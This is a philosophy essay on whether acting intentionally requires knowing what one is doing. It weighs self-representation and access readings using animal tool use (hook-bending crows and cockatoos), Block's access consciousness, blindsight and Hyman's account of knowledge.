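*Hurley's Transcendental Enactivism* traces Hurley's view to an argument in Kant, who held that the "I think" must be able to accompany all my representations. On one interpretation, this means that a perception is mine because I can focus on it in thought. Hurley agrees that having a single point of view on the world depends on being able to do something, but denies that it depends on applying concepts. One reason is that many animals seem to have such a point of view but may not be able to make judgments.

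Her other reason, the "just more content" argument, applies to human beings too. Suppose that I see a pencil and see something red, and we want to explain why both perceptions belong to one point of view. Adding a further state, with the content that the two perceptions belong together, doesn't help, because we would then have to explain why all three states belong to one point of view. If this is right, a dog doesn't need an extra thought that all of this is happening to *it*. Its perceptions belong together because of how its perceptions and actions depend on each other.

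### The animal and its subsystems

A sceptic might say that only the dog's brain keeps track of these things. One explanation of how we tell our own movements from movements in the world is that the brain copies each command to the muscles and uses the copy to predict how sensory input will change. We can describe this mechanism without saying that the animal itself represents anything. Similarly, when you turn your head, a reflex turns your eyes the other way to keep the image steady. The reflex depends on information about your head, but it would be odd to say that you know about your head just because you have the reflex.

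Hurley answers that information belongs to the animal, and not just to some part of it, when its effect on what the animal does depends on the animal's other states. In the reflex, a given turn of the head produces much the same turn of the eyes whatever you are trying to do. But a dog that has run past its bone may turn back for it, or keep going if a bigger dog is already there. To explain what the dog does, we have to consider what else it perceives and wants, and assume that these fit together in a minimally rational way. Hurley points out that we attribute any content to a person or an animal on these same grounds. So if we accept that the dog itself perceives the bone, it would be arbitrary to insist that only its brain has information about where the dog is.

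This argument assumes that the dog has intentions, which would be a problem if we wanted to explain intentions in terms of self-representation. But the knowledge condition requires only that whoever acts intentionally knows what she is doing, not that the knowledge comes first. Hurley thinks that perception and agency depend on each other, so neither has to come first.

She also points out that an animal could have a perspective without being conscious, because unconscious perceptions and intentions might depend on each other in the same way. In her view, a perspective is a form of *self-consciousness* only if its contents are conscious. This qualification may not matter much for the knowledge condition, which doesn't require conscious belief. But we can't conclude that a creature is aware of itself just because it keeps track of its own movements.

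It is less clear that perspective gives an animal the knowledge that the condition requires. A cat stalking a bird keeps track of how its view changes as it moves. But it is stalking the bird intentionally, so it must know what it is doing under *that* description. Bermúdez and Hurley were trying to explain self-consciousness, not the knowledge condition, and they mostly describe information about position and movement. To meet the condition, the cat would also have to represent its movements as leading to something it wants.

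### Birds that make hooks

*Practically Rational Animals* (Hegarty, 2025) connects self-representation with means and ends through an argument about tool use. Suppose a bird wants food at the bottom of a tube and has only a straight piece of wire. It bends the wire into a hook and pulls the food out. It seems that the bird had to represent the hook before it existed and combine this with its goal. Hegarty argues that the bird must do this through its own active thinking, and that the best explanation of how it does so includes non-conceptual self-representation.

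He concludes that if animals reason about means and ends in a way that involves individual innovation, they are likely to be self-conscious. This puts him between neo-Kantians, who think that rational creatures must have a conceptual grasp of themselves, and empiricists, who think that animals can be rational without being self-conscious at all.

Hegarty compares the bird's self-representation to the "essential indexical", a phrase from John Perry's work on why "I" is indispensable in explaining what people do. Marcus's man in the restaurant illustrates the idea. He thinks someone else is tracking in mud, and we wouldn't expect him to wipe his feet until he realizes that *he* is doing it. Similarly, a bird might represent a hook lifting food out of a tube, but it would have no reason to bend the wire unless it somehow represented the hook as one it could make itself.

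In *Cocka-Tooling Around* (2026), Hegarty applies the argument to Goffin's cockatoos. On his account, the bird has to keep track of its body as its own in thoughts about both its present situation and what is possible. He suggests that self-consciousness may have emerged because it allowed animals to bring these two kinds of thought together.

The best-known hook-bender is Betty, a captive New Caledonian crow. *Shaping of Hooks in New Caledonian Crows* (Weir, Chappell and Kacelnik, 2002) describes how she bent a straight wire and used it to lift a small bucket of food out of a vertical pipe. She did this during an experiment on choosing between tools, after her mate had flown off with the one that worked. Scientific American's *Crafty Crow Rivals Primates in Toolmaking* reports that she did it again in nine of ten valid trials. Weir and Kacelnik later gave her new materials that she had to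 bend for some tasks and straighten for others. According to *A New Caledonian crow (Corvus moneduloides) creatively re-designs tools* (2006), she quickly developed new bending techniques and made the right change on four of the five trials that required unbending.

Betty had spent her early life in the wild, so she may have been following a routine that is normal for her species when she seemed to be inventing solutions to problems she had never met. In *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows*, Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues (2016) describe how 18 wild-caught crows made 85 hooked tools out of sticks, and ten of the birds bent the shafts. They usually held the stick underfoot and bent it with their bills, but one bird wedged its stick into a hole and pulled the shaft sideways, as Betty had done with her wire. Rutz and colleagues don't rule out that Betty understood the task, but they suggest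 it would have helped to test whether she also bent the wire when she didn't need to.

Their explanation is similar to the *teleofunctionalist* view that Hegarty rejects. On this view, a process of selection, rather than the bird's own thinking, has already brought together its goal and its representation of a tool. For example, crows that bent their tools may have got more food and left more offspring, so crows now tend to bend tools when trying to get food. Social learning could produce a similar result. A crow could then make a good hook without thinking of itself as making one.

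Birds that don't use tools in the wild are a better test of the two explanations. Bird and Emery (2009), in *Insightful problem solving and creative tool modification by captive nontool-using rooks*, report that captive rooks shaped hooks out of wire. Laumer, Bugnyar and colleagues (2017) note in *Can hook-bending be let off the hook?* that three of the four rooks succeeded on their first trial, but only after experience with ready-made hooks. Rooks also build nests out of twigs, so they might have a natural tendency to twist and bend things.

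Laumer and colleagues therefore tested 13 Goffin's cockatoos, which nest in tree holes. The researchers had found no evidence that these birds habitually use tools in the wild. The cockatoos had made straight tools before but had never used hooks or bendable materials. In the bending task, they had to use a straight pipe cleaner to lift a basket containing a piece of cashew nut out of a vertical tube. In the unbending task, the nut was in a horizontal tube and the pipe cleaner was bent. Both tasks also included a piece of string, which was useless. Before the tests, the birds watched someone wrap a pipe cleaner and a piece of string round a pen, so they could see that the pipe cleaner kept its new shape and the string didn't. One group then practised with tools that were already the right shape, and a control group did not.

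No bird solved either problem on its first trial. Three of the 13 eventually made hooks, and four straightened the wire. Two of the hook-makers, Fini and Figaro, had practised with ready-made hooks, but the third, Moneypenny, was in the control group. She first succeeded in her ninth session, after bending the wire into hook-like shapes in seven of the previous eight. In their successful trials, Fini and Moneypenny usually bent the wire, immediately turned it round and used the hooked end. Fini did so 93 per cent of the time, and Moneypenny 74 per cent.

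Laumer and colleagues doubt that random movements followed by trial and error could explain these results. The birds had to do several things accurately and in the right order, and they got a reward only at the end. They also tried various ways of bending the wire instead of repeating one sequence. But the researchers say it is unclear whether Moneypenny needed a mental representation of a hook, and that she may have started bending the wire out of frustration.

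The cockatoos make an evolutionary explanation of hook-bending less plausible, at least for this species. It is harder to tell whether they solved the problem *in thought*, as Hegarty claims in his later paper. Moneypenny's eight unsuccessful sessions look more like playing with the wire than carrying out a plan. But she might have known roughly what shape she wanted and had trouble making it, as people often do when they first try to make a pot. A bird could also discover by accident that a bent wire works and then learn to bend it better. To rule this out, we would need to look more closely at what each bird did before it first succeeded, because later successes fit either explanation.

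The ten cockatoos that never made a hook don't count against Hegarty's argument, which infers self-representation from innovation but doesn't claim that every agent that represents itself can innovate. Children up to the age of five generally fail the same kind of task, and most succeed only at about eight, but a four-year-old can say "I" and tell us what she is doing. So an agent can represent itself and still be bad at inventing tools.

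### Leaving oneself out of the picture

Even if a cockatoo thinks of a hook before making one, it may not have to think of itself. Musholt raises this objection against Bermúdez. She agrees that animals and infants represent the world without concepts and that perception gives them plenty of information about themselves, but she denies that they represent this information *as being about themselves*.

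Musholt too relies on an idea of Perry's. If I look out of the window and say "It's raining", what I say is true only if it is raining where I am. But I don't need to mention a place, because I can see only the weather here. She thinks that perception leaves out the self for the same reason. A dog always sees things from its own position, so it would gain nothing by also representing *whose* position it is. She therefore distinguishes having a perspective on the world from being aware of having one.

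This objection applies to Hurley's example too. When I turn my head, I have to take account of my own movement to see the cup correctly. But perhaps I represent only that the cup is still. Information about my movement may affect how I see the cup without being part of what I see. Musholt suggests that even if I notice that I am moving, I may be experiencing motion from the inside, without representing myself as the thing that moves.

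Musholt also argues that Bermúdez can't easily explain why we don't misidentify ourselves. If my experience represented me, it should be able to misrepresent who I am, just as it can misrepresent how my legs are arranged. If it doesn't represent me at all, there is nobody for me to misidentify. I use the concept of myself only when I then judge that *my* legs are crossed. Schwenkler, who believes that vision does represent where the perceiver is, asked her whether it was impossible for a view like his to explain this. She admitted that she wasn't sure she had a convincing argument that it was.

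A defender of self-representation can reasonably reply that body sense might refer to the animal whose body it is simply because of how it works. The word "I" similarly refers to a speaker by a rule, without her having to pick herself out. The absence of this kind of mistake would then be compatible with either view.

The comparison with the weather also suggests when an animal would need to represent itself. We do mention places when we discuss the weather in more than one, for example on the phone to someone in another city. Similarly, a creature might need to represent itself when it thinks about situations other than the one it is in. Hegarty's argument could help here, because his cockatoo has to connect its present situation with a possible one in which it has a hook.

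But it might not help enough. Someone planning a picnic in the local park can wonder whether it will rain tomorrow without mentioning the park, because she is thinking about another time but not another place. Likewise, if the cockatoo considers only possibilities in which it does the bending itself, it may not have to represent whose beak does the bending. A better test would be whether a bird could take account of the difference between itself and others, for instance by making one kind of hook for its own use and another for a bird with a shorter reach.

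The self-representation reading could hold even if Musholt is right. The knowledge condition is about knowing what one is doing, and the dog might represent the *digging* without representing the digger. It wouldn't confuse its own digging with another dog's, because it is aware of its own from the inside and has to watch the other dog. This would fit Anscombe's view that "I" doesn't refer to anything. If Vashti can know that she is cracking an egg without referring to herself, it seems unfair to expect more of the dog. However, the name "self-representation" would then be misleading, since the animal would represent what it is doing but not itself.

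### Whether keeping track is knowing

Even if the dog represents its digging, and perhaps itself, it may not *know* that it is digging, since knowledge seems to require belief, and belief may require concepts. A representation can also be accurate without being knowledge. Suppose someone's neck muscles work only now and then, and she can't feel whether her head has moved. If she represents herself as turning her head whenever she tries to turn it, she will sometimes be right, but only by luck.

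A defender could deny that belief requires concepts, a question Hurley deliberately leaves open, or say that the concepts are very simple. In a comment on Musholt's post, Rocco Gennaro suggests that "I"-thoughts come in degrees, and that the most primitive are a kind of bodily awareness which already involves concepts. This would make it easier to say that the dog knows what it is doing. But the dog's self-knowledge would then be conceptual, and we would be back to the conceptual reading with a weaker notion of a concept.

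A more interesting reply is that practical knowledge isn't knowledge *that* something is the case. If Anscombe's shopper buys the wrong thing, his shopping list isn't false, whereas a detective's record of the shopper's purchases would be false if it didn't match them. So we might compare the state that guides an action to an instruction, such as a recipe. A recipe is neither true nor false, but it can be good or bad, and a cook can follow it well or badly.

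Musholt similarly suggests that we should understand non-conceptual content in general as a form of *know-how*, which consists in skilled interaction with the world. Following Adrian Cussins, she adds that we should assess it by how well it guides action, not by whether it is true. She calls this only a sketch, but it shows how the reply might work. The dog knows how to dig, what to do when it hits a root and when to stop, and none of this requires a belief about itself.

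This would also help with people who often fail, such as Pujols. He may not know, as he swings, that he is getting a hit, but nobody doubts that he knows how to hit a baseball.

*Intellectualists* hold that know-how itself consists in knowing facts. One of their arguments is that skill requires propositional knowledge because we exercise skills in acting intentionally, and acting intentionally requires such knowledge. This argument won't persuade anyone who thinks the dog digs intentionally without propositional knowledge, because they reject the second premise.

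A more serious difficulty is that know-how isn't normally knowledge of what one is doing *now*. Even when she is asleep, Vashti knows how to make a soufflé. The defender therefore has to say that an agent knows what she is doing when she is *using* her know-how. But suppose that the man who says he didn't know he was sawing a plank is making even strokes and easing off whenever the saw sticks. He is clearly using his know-how, so he seems to know, in this sense, that he is sawing. Yet his answer was supposed to show that he wasn't sawing the plank intentionally.

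The defender could reply that the case is impossible, because nobody could guide a saw so carefully without some grasp of what he was doing. If the man is only unable to *report* what he is doing, like someone who locks her door while thinking about work, then perhaps he is sawing intentionally after all. His answer would still be good evidence that he wasn't, since adults can usually report such things, but it would only be evidence. Anscombe gave the agent's answers a more central role, because she used them to explain what intentional action is.

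Appealing to know-how also makes it harder to see why the agent must represent herself. A dog's skill in digging is mostly skill in dealing with earth, roots and bones. Musholt can consistently hold that non-conceptual content is know-how and that it leaves out the self. A defender of the self-representation reading can't accept both claims so easily, because they need a state that guides the digging and also registers that the dog is digging.

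Such a state is easy to imagine. To correct its digging, the dog has to compare how far it has got with what it is trying to reach. If it still can't get at the bone, it digs further. A state that keeps track of this contains information about what the dog is doing and affects what it does next. Hurley's account explains how an animal could have this information, and the appeal to know-how explains why having it might count as knowledge without belief. This seems the most promising version of the reading. But someone who thinks all knowledge is knowledge of facts will say the dog is only controlling its digging, and we can't refute them just by describing the control in more detail.

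### Agents that keep track of what they are doing

If keeping track of one's actions in this way counts as knowledge, many agents without concepts can meet the knowledge condition. The one-year-old who pulls a blanket to get a toy, for example, seems to keep track of the fact that the toy comes closer *as she pulls*. If it started rolling towards her on its own, we would expect her to stop pulling and wait for it. She can do this without a concept of pulling or of herself. Much the same is true of the cat stalking a bird and the dog digging for its bone.

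The reading excludes roots that grow towards water and hearts that pump blood, since neither represents what it is doing. Insects are harder to classify. A fly may need information about its own movement to steer, but on Hurley's view the fly itself has this information only if how it uses the information also depends on what else it perceives and wants. The more fixed its responses are, the less reason we have to think it knows what it is doing.

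Hegarty's argument gives us a special reason to think that animals that invent new tools represent themselves. But restricting the reading to these animals would exclude the dog, the one-year-old, and the cockatoos that never made a hook but tried to get the nut with the wire as it was. These cockatoos seem to have acted as intentionally as Moneypenny. Hegarty treats innovation as evidence of self-representation, and his argument doesn't imply that animals that never innovate lack it.

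Human adults meet the condition too, but perhaps not in the same way. Hurley thinks that animals and infants may have non-conceptual self-consciousness even if adults don't share it, because having concepts may change how we represent ourselves. If so, the woman with the camera knows that she is creeping up on the bird by having a thought about it, and the cat knows that it is stalking the bird by keeping track of what it is doing. We would then have to explain why both count as knowledge, as we had to on Marcus's account of animal action. But the self-representation reading at least gives some account of what the cat's knowledge consists in, which Marcus admits he can't yet give.

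The reading may also admit agents that aren't conscious. Hurley allows that we could correctly interpret a sophisticated robot as an intentional agent even if it had no experiences. If it kept track of how its perceptions depended on its actions, it would have a perspective but, by her definition, no self-consciousness. Anyone who wants to exclude the robot would have to add a requirement to practical knowledge that the agent's representation of what it is doing be conscious. That might exclude some people too, such as a woman who locks her front door without being conscious of doing so.

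## Access consciousness and having a reason

Whether this woman is conscious of locking her door depends on what "conscious" means. She may have no experience of turning the key, but she still turns it because she is leaving the house, and she would have left the door unlocked if she had been expecting a plumber. The philosopher Ned Block argued in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995) that we use one word for two different things. He calls experience *phenomenal consciousness* and uses *access consciousness* for the availability of information for reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech.

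The access reading starts from this second idea. It requires an agent to have access to the considerations she acts on, for example, that she is going out or that there is a bone in the ground.

### What Block means by access

On Block's definition, a state is access-conscious if being in that state makes its content:

1. poised for use as a premise in reasoning,
2. poised for the rational control of action, and
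3. poised for the rational control of speech.

Suppose Vashti sees that the milk is boiling over. She can infer that the hob will need cleaning, turn down the gas, and tell her daughter to keep back. Block borrows the phrase "inferentially promiscuous" for content like this, which Vashti can combine with all sorts of other beliefs in her reasoning. "Poised" means ready and waiting.

According to Block, the three conditions are jointly sufficient, but not all of them are necessary. He says the condition about speech is unnecessary because he wants to allow that chimpanzees and other animals without language have access-conscious states. He also thinks that "very much lower animals" than humans have such states. He doesn't say that the other two conditions are strictly necessary. He treats access consciousness as a cluster concept, which groups features that usually occur together. Speech has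 the least weight in the cluster, although what people say is often our best evidence of what they have access to.

Twelve years later, in *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience*, Block moved even further from speech and wrote about "cognitive accessibility". People with the most severe form of aphasia can't produce or understand language, but they can still make clear what they want, as a small child can. Block also discusses a patient who seemed to be in a vegetative state but showed the same brain activity as healthy people when Adrian Owen and his colleagues asked her to imagine playing tennis. One critic suggested that the word "tennis" had triggered this activity automatically, but Owen replied that it lasted for 30 seconds, until he asked her to stop. Block takes this as evidence that she was doing something intentionally, though she could neither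 speak nor move.

Block had already dropped the word "poised" in *Some Concepts of Consciousness*, a revised version of the 1995 article. For access consciousness, he instead requires that the mind has "broadcast" a representation, so that the agent can use it freely in reasoning and it can directly guide her rational actions, including her reports. The word "broadcast" comes from Bernard Baars's theory that conscious representations are those the brain sends to many of its systems at once.

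The reason for the change was that being poised is only a readiness to do something, whereas an experience is actually going on. Stoljar's *In Praise of Poise* discusses Tyler Burge's example of the difference. Burge might be imagining a rainy night in Salisbury while his mind is also working on some philosophy. He could use the philosophical thoughts at any moment, but they aren't conscious until he turns to them. Stoljar doubts that talk of broadcasting helps, because he sees no reason why these thoughts couldn't be broadcast too. He would keep the word "poised" and add that the readiness must come from attention.

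For a theory of intentional action, Block's earlier wording seems better than either replacement. When Jones walks up the road to buy milk, he may be thinking about football most of the way, without attending to the fact that he has run out of milk. It would be odd to say that his brain is broadcasting that fact at every step, but it is still his reason for walking, and he would stop if he passed a milk float. The access that matters here is a readiness to use the fact, even if such readiness isn't enough to make a thought conscious.

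### From acting for a reason to having access to it

We can now set out the argument for the access reading. It draws on ideas from Anscombe, Block and Hurley, but none of them puts it in this form:

1. To do something intentionally is to do it for a reason.
2. A consideration can be an agent's reason only if it is available to her reasoning and her control of what she does.
3. If a consideration is available to her in this way, she is access-conscious of it.
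4. So acting intentionally requires access to the considerations one acts on, and it requires no thought about oneself.

The conclusion goes further than the premises, which show at most that access is *necessary* for acting intentionally. Frey and Marcus could accept every premise and add that the agent must also know what she is doing. To rule this out, we have to assume that an agent who has access to her reason needs no other knowledge to act on it.

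This assumption is somewhat plausible, because most of the considerations we act on are about the world. A driver stops because the light is red, which isn't a fact about her. Block distinguishes access consciousness from *self-consciousness*, which is having a concept of oneself and being able to use it, and from thinking that one is in a certain mental state. The driver needs access to the colour of the light, but she needn't think about the fact that she is seeing it. Rosenthal (2008) draws a similar contrast. He writes that we plainly function better for being conscious of various things, but that it is much less clear that it helps if our own psychological states are conscious too.

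Some reasons are about the agent. If Vashti leaves a party early because she promised her daughter she would, she has to be able to think about what she herself promised. So the argument could show only that acting intentionally doesn't always require thoughts about oneself. Even a dog that digs for a bone needs information about where the bone is relative to its body, but Hurley's perspectival self-consciousness could supply this without the dog thinking about itself.

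### The man who doodles

Anscombe would reject the claim that all intentional action is done for a reason, because of cases like a man who doodles for no reason. She compares asking him why he is doodling to asking someone how much money is in their pocket, which makes sense even if the answer is "None". If she is right, he is doodling intentionally, but there seems to be no consideration for him to have access to.

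The doodler's reason might be that he feels like doodling. But this is a fact about himself, so if he needs access to it, he has to think about himself after all. Also, "I just felt like it" sounds more like saying that one had no reason than like giving one.

Another suggestion is that he acts on considerations *while* doodling. He turns his pen when he gets to the edge of the page, and he shades in a box because he has drawn one. This may be true of doodling, but it is much less plausible for someone idly humming a single note.

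A more promising approach is to consider what would make the doodler stop. If someone told him that he was drawing on a colleague's will, he would put down his pen. So considerations available to him control his doodling, even though none of them is his reason for doing it. A twitching eyelid isn't under this kind of control. We could therefore claim that everyone who acts intentionally can continue or stop for reasons, instead of claiming that they all act for a reason.

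However, this doesn't capture the distinction Anscombe wanted to draw. Imagine a second man doodling on the same will. When we ask him why, he says, "Oh, I didn't know I was". He too would stop as soon as we told him what the paper was. By Anscombe's test, only the first man was doodling intentionally, and the obvious difference between them is that he knew what he was doing. A defender of the access reading could reply that the second man was also doodling intentionally but wasn't paying attention, like the woman who locks her door. This reply is consistent, but it gives up one of the cases that made the knowledge condition attractive. The access reading explains purposeful actions much better than idle ones.

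### When a fact explains an action but isn't the agent's reason

It is easier to defend the claim that a consideration has to be available to an agent to be her reason. Block describes someone who is deep in conversation when he realizes at noon that a pneumatic drill has been digging up the street outside for some time. In Block's view, he was hearing the drill all along but had access to the noise only from noon. Suppose, to extend the example, that he had been raising his voice since half past eleven. The drill explains why he was talking loudly before noon, but it wasn't his *reason* for it. If he keeps his voice raised after noon to make himself heard over the drill, the drill is then his reason.

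Before noon, he presumably doesn't know that he is shouting either, so the other two readings can explain the difference just as well. But suppose that at a quarter to twelve he notices that he is shouting and has no idea why. He now knows what he is doing, but we wouldn't say he is doing it on purpose. This seems to favour the access reading. Defenders of the conceptual reading could reply that he found out by hearing himself shout, and that an agent's knowledge of her intentional actions doesn't come from observation.

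Unconscious motives are a harder test. Block mentions a Freudian desire to kill one's father, which might show up in slips and dreams but isn't freely available for reasoning or for guiding action. If a man with this desire knocks over his father's favourite vase, we may suspect that the desire contributed, but few of us would say that he intentionally broke the vase to hurt his father. We would expect this if reasons have to be accessible.

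Suppose a man regularly visits his rich aunt and sincerely believes that he does it out of kindness. He visits more often when she talks about changing her will, and he stops when she leaves everything to an animal shelter. He seems to have been visiting her for the money, but he couldn't have told us so or used this motive as a premise in reasoning about himself. If the money was nevertheless his reason, then a reason only has to be available for controlling the action flexibly, not for speech or for reasoning in general.

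Block's notion of access consciousness seems to require more than the access reading does. It combines several uses of information that normally occur together, but a reason for acting may be available for only one of them.

Flexibility comes in degrees, as some patients with epilepsy illustrate. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield described people who mechanically went on walking, driving home or playing the piano during a seizure. Block thinks these patients most obviously lack access, because they can hardly make new kinds of decisions. Some philosophers have instead taken them to lack experience. One patient walking home through a crowd stepped aside for the people in front of him, but if the police had closed his usual road, he probably couldn't have used this fact to choose another route. It seems reasonable to say that he was walking home intentionally only to a limited extent, and the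 access reading can explain why.

### Guessing and acting because the light flashed

*Blindsight* is the best-known example of information affecting what people do without being accessible to them. People with damage to the primary visual cortex, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex, often have blind areas in their visual fields. If they are shown a line in such an area and asked what they saw, they say "Nothing". But if they are asked to guess whether the line was vertical or horizontal, they may be right much more often than chance. Some patients can guess where something is, which way it is moving, or whether it is an X or an O. If asked to reach for an object they say they can't see, they can shape their hands to fit it.

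Blindsight patients don't use information from their blind field of their own accord. Hurley reports that new patients tend to protest that they can't do the task because they can't see anything. When persuaded to guess, they are usually surprised to hear how well they have done. They get used to guessing after a while, but somebody still has to tell them when to do it. The psychologist Anthony Marcel remarked that a thirsty patient wouldn't reach for a glass of water in his blind field. Block allows Marcel some "poetic license", since the patient probably couldn't make out the shape of a glass.

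Hurley also cites experiments on monkeys with similar damage. Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig found that monkeys could reliably locate lights in their blind fields when they had to choose a location. But when the monkeys could also classify what they had been shown, they grouped these lights with trials in which there was no light. Tirin Moore and colleagues found that monkeys could look towards a light in the blind field when they got a cue, but not without one. This need for a cue is harder to explain as caution than the first result, since the monkeys in the first experiment might just have treated a very faint light as no light.

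To explain what is missing, Hurley compares guessing with acting because a light has flashed. Suppose I intend to push a lever if a light flashes. I see the flash and push the lever. The light triggers my intention and is my reason for pushing. A blindsight patient might push the same lever at the same moment, and information about the light might have led him to push it. But he intends to guess when he gets a cue. The cue gives him a reason to act, and the light only influences his choice.

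The patient still makes his guess intentionally. If we ask him why he pointed to the left, he might say "No reason, I was only guessing", much as Anscombe's doodler does. It is less clear whether he is intentionally pointing *at the light*. He is trying to, and he succeeds more often than not. Unlike Fred, who guessed the ten-digit code, he doesn't succeed by luck. If control is what makes a success intentional, as Shepherd and Carter believe, then he may well be pointing at the light intentionally, even though he doesn't know that he is and has no access to where the light is.

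This need not be an objection to the access reading, because we all carry out our intentions using information we can't access. When Vashti reaches for an egg, her fingers open to about the right width before she touches it, though she couldn't say how wide that is. The egg's width affects how she reaches, but it isn't one of her reasons for reaching. Similarly, the position of the light guides the patient's hand, but his reason for pointing is that the experimenter asked him to, and he has access to that reason. So blindsight shows the difference between a fact that influences what we do and a fact we act *on*, not that people can do intentionally only what they have full information about.

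### Intentional access

Hurley uses the notion of *intentional access* to describe what the blindsight patient lacks. An agent has intentional access to a piece of information if she meets two conditions:

- **The background condition.** She has the normal ability to form intentions whose content the information supplies, such as the intention to press a button if a face is familiar. "Normal" means partly that nobody has to cue her, force her to choose, or persuade her to guess.
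- **The success condition.** She forms, or is able to form, *correct* intentions to act on just this information. If she intends to press the button now, it must be because she has the information that the face is familiar.

The success condition concerns what she intends or tries to do, even if she fails to do it. If her hand is occasionally paralysed, she may fail to press the button when she sees her brother. But she is still trying to press it because his face is familiar, so she has access to that information.

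By contrast, a person with *prosopagnosia* can't recognize faces, even those of close relatives. She may react more quickly to her brother's name if his picture appears beside it, so part of her brain registers whose face it is. But she can't carry out a plan to say hello to anyone whose face is familiar, because she can't tell which faces are familiar.

Psychologists often classify tasks by whether the instructions mention the relevant information. Hurley thinks this is the wrong test, because a blindsight patient's instructions mention the light even though he has no access to it. A test based on what the agent intends also works for creatures that can't follow verbal instructions.

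| | Block's access consciousness | Hurley's intentional access |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can do with the information | Reason with it, act on it and usually report it | Form intentions with it and act for the reason it gives |
| Whether she must be able to use it for many different purposes | Yes, since it must be free for use in reasoning | No, it may serve only her present needs |
| Whether she must think about her own mental states | No | No |

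Hurley's weaker notion suits the access reading better. The man who visits his aunt has intentional access to the state of her will, even if he never reasons openly about it. A cat might be able to use the information that there is a bird in the tree only for hunting, but that information could still be its reason for staying below the tree. Whether information tied to one context can give an agent a reason depends on whether reasons require concepts.

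Hurley calls intentional access a form of self-consciousness, at least when the information is conscious. She means that the contents of an agent's own states are available to the agent as reasons. The agent's intentions are about lights and faces, not about those states.

However, the access reading may be circular. Hurley was trying to explain what consciousness requires, and she took acting intentionally for a reason as given. The access reading uses access to explain what acting intentionally requires. If having access to a fact just *is* being able to act intentionally for the reason it gives, then it is trivially true that people who act for a reason have access to it. Hurley describes her account as a placeholder until we can say when information supplies an agent's reason rather than merely influencing her.

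We can partly avoid the circularity by looking for signs of access that we can identify without assuming that the agent is acting for a reason. One is whether she uses the information without a cue, and another is whether she uses it differently when she wants something else. These tests distinguish the cat from the blindsight patient, so the requirement has some content. But they don't fully explain what it is for a fact to be someone's reason, and the access reading needs that explanation too.

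### Superblindsight

Block imagines a patient who learns to prompt himself instead of waiting for an experimenter to ask. The patient announces that he now knows there is a horizontal line in his blind field, though he can't see it. The information just pops into his mind, the way some people always seem to know what time it is. Block calls this *superblindsight*.

The superblindsighter could act for reasons that an ordinary blindsight patient can't use. If the experimenter offered a prize for pressing a button whenever an X appeared, he could press it *because* there was an X. Yet he denies having any visual experience of the X. If we believe him, an agent can have access to something without experiencing it. Hurley accepts this possibility, so she treats access as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. This leaves open whether intentional action also requires experience.

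Block doesn't claim that any real person is a superblindsighter. A monkey called Helen lost almost all of her visual cortex and could still, in some situations, act without prompting as though she could see. But she may really have been able to see, because some of her visual cortex remained. A patient known as GY sometimes knows that there is something in his blind field while claiming to see nothing, but he also seems to have some kind of sensation. The superblindsighter shows only that the idea of access without experience isn't contradictory.

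One could object that the superblindsighter *is* conscious of his thought that there is an X. Block agrees, but says that he is talking about the perceptual state that gives rise to this thought. It is doubtful whether that state counts as accessible if it makes the information available only by causing a thought. Block credits a version of this problem to Paul Horwich and leaves it unresolved. The access reading doesn't need to resolve it, since that reading depends on whether the agent can act because there is an X, not on which of his states makes this possible.

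An ordinary blindsight patient who has learned that he guesses well might think, "I've just guessed that it's an X, and my guesses are usually right, so it's probably an X." He can then use the X as a reason, as the superblindsighter can, but only because he can think about himself and his guesses. The superblindsighter doesn't need to think about himself this way, and neither does someone who simply sees the X. Thinking about oneself can be a way of getting access to a fact, but it isn't the usual way.

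The example also shows how little detail an agent needs. Block distinguishes three grades of access. An ordinary blindsight patient has poor access, and normal vision usually gives us very good access. The superblindsighter's access is in between, since he knows that there is an X but not what typeface it is in. Block points out that our peripheral vision is also limited. If you wave a coloured object near your ear, you may see it move without being able to tell what colour it is. But a cyclist who brakes because something moved at the edge of her vision is braking for a reason, and she can act on the little she saw without anyone making her guess.

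### Whether access to a reason is knowledge of one's action

According to the knowledge condition, a dog that is intentionally digging must know *that it is digging*. On the access reading, the dog needs access to the fact that there is a bone in the ground. This seems to change the original requirement in two ways, replacing knowledge with access and the fact about the digging with a fact about the bone.

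The philosopher John Hyman offers an answer to the first point. His 1999 paper "How Knowledge Works" argues that to know a fact is to be able to use it as a reason for doing, believing or wanting something. Hyman starts with what knowledge enables us to do, whereas philosophers usually start with true belief and ask what we have to add to get knowledge. If he is right, a dog that can dig because there is a bone in the ground knows that there is a bone there.

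This account fits blindsight well. The ordinary patient's brain has the information that there is an X, but *he* doesn't know that there is one, because he can't use it as a reason. The superblindsighter can, and it seems natural for him to say "Now I know".

Access to a consideration may not always be knowledge, because we also act on considerations that turn out to be false. Searle's cat waits under a tree because it takes the bird to be up there. If the bird has flown away unnoticed, the cat can't know that the bird is in the tree, but it is waiting just as intentionally. Hyman's account covers only reasons that are facts, though in some cases we can find another fact that the agent is acting on. For example, the cat may know that the bird *went* into the tree. A man who runs for a bus may not know that it is about to leave if his timetable is unreliable, but he does know the departure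 time it lists. There may not always be such a fact. If someone runs out of a building because she is hallucinating a fire, we might say that her reason is that there seems to be a fire, but she would say that her reason was the fire.

Even where Hyman's account applies, it doesn't show that an agent who knows about the bone also knows that it is digging. By his test, Vashti knows that she is whisking egg whites if she can use that fact as a reason, which she can easily do, for instance by letting the phone ring because she is whisking. The woman at her front door can do the same, since she might ignore a call because she is locking up, without giving any thought to what she is doing. This helps to explain how adults can know what they are doing without consciously thinking about it.

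It is hard to tell whether a dog can use the fact that it is digging in the same way. When it stops and puts its nose in the hole, it may do so because the hole is deep enough, which is a fact about the hole. We would need to find something the dog does that facts about the bone and the hole can't explain. Suppose its owner always shouts at it for digging up the lawn. If the dog keeps looking at the back door while it digs, but not while it lies beside the hole or watches another dog dig, it might be glancing at the door because *it* is digging. A simpler explanation would be that it has learned to associate the feeling of digging with shouting.

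If the dog uses the fact that it is digging as a reason, then it knows what it is doing, but it also represents what it is doing, so the access reading is no longer an alternative to the self-representation reading. If the dog has access only to facts about the bone and the hole, it may be acting for a reason, but it doesn't satisfy the knowledge condition as Setiya states it. The access reading is therefore better understood as a replacement for the condition. It still requires the agent to know something, or at least have access to something, but it changes what that is.

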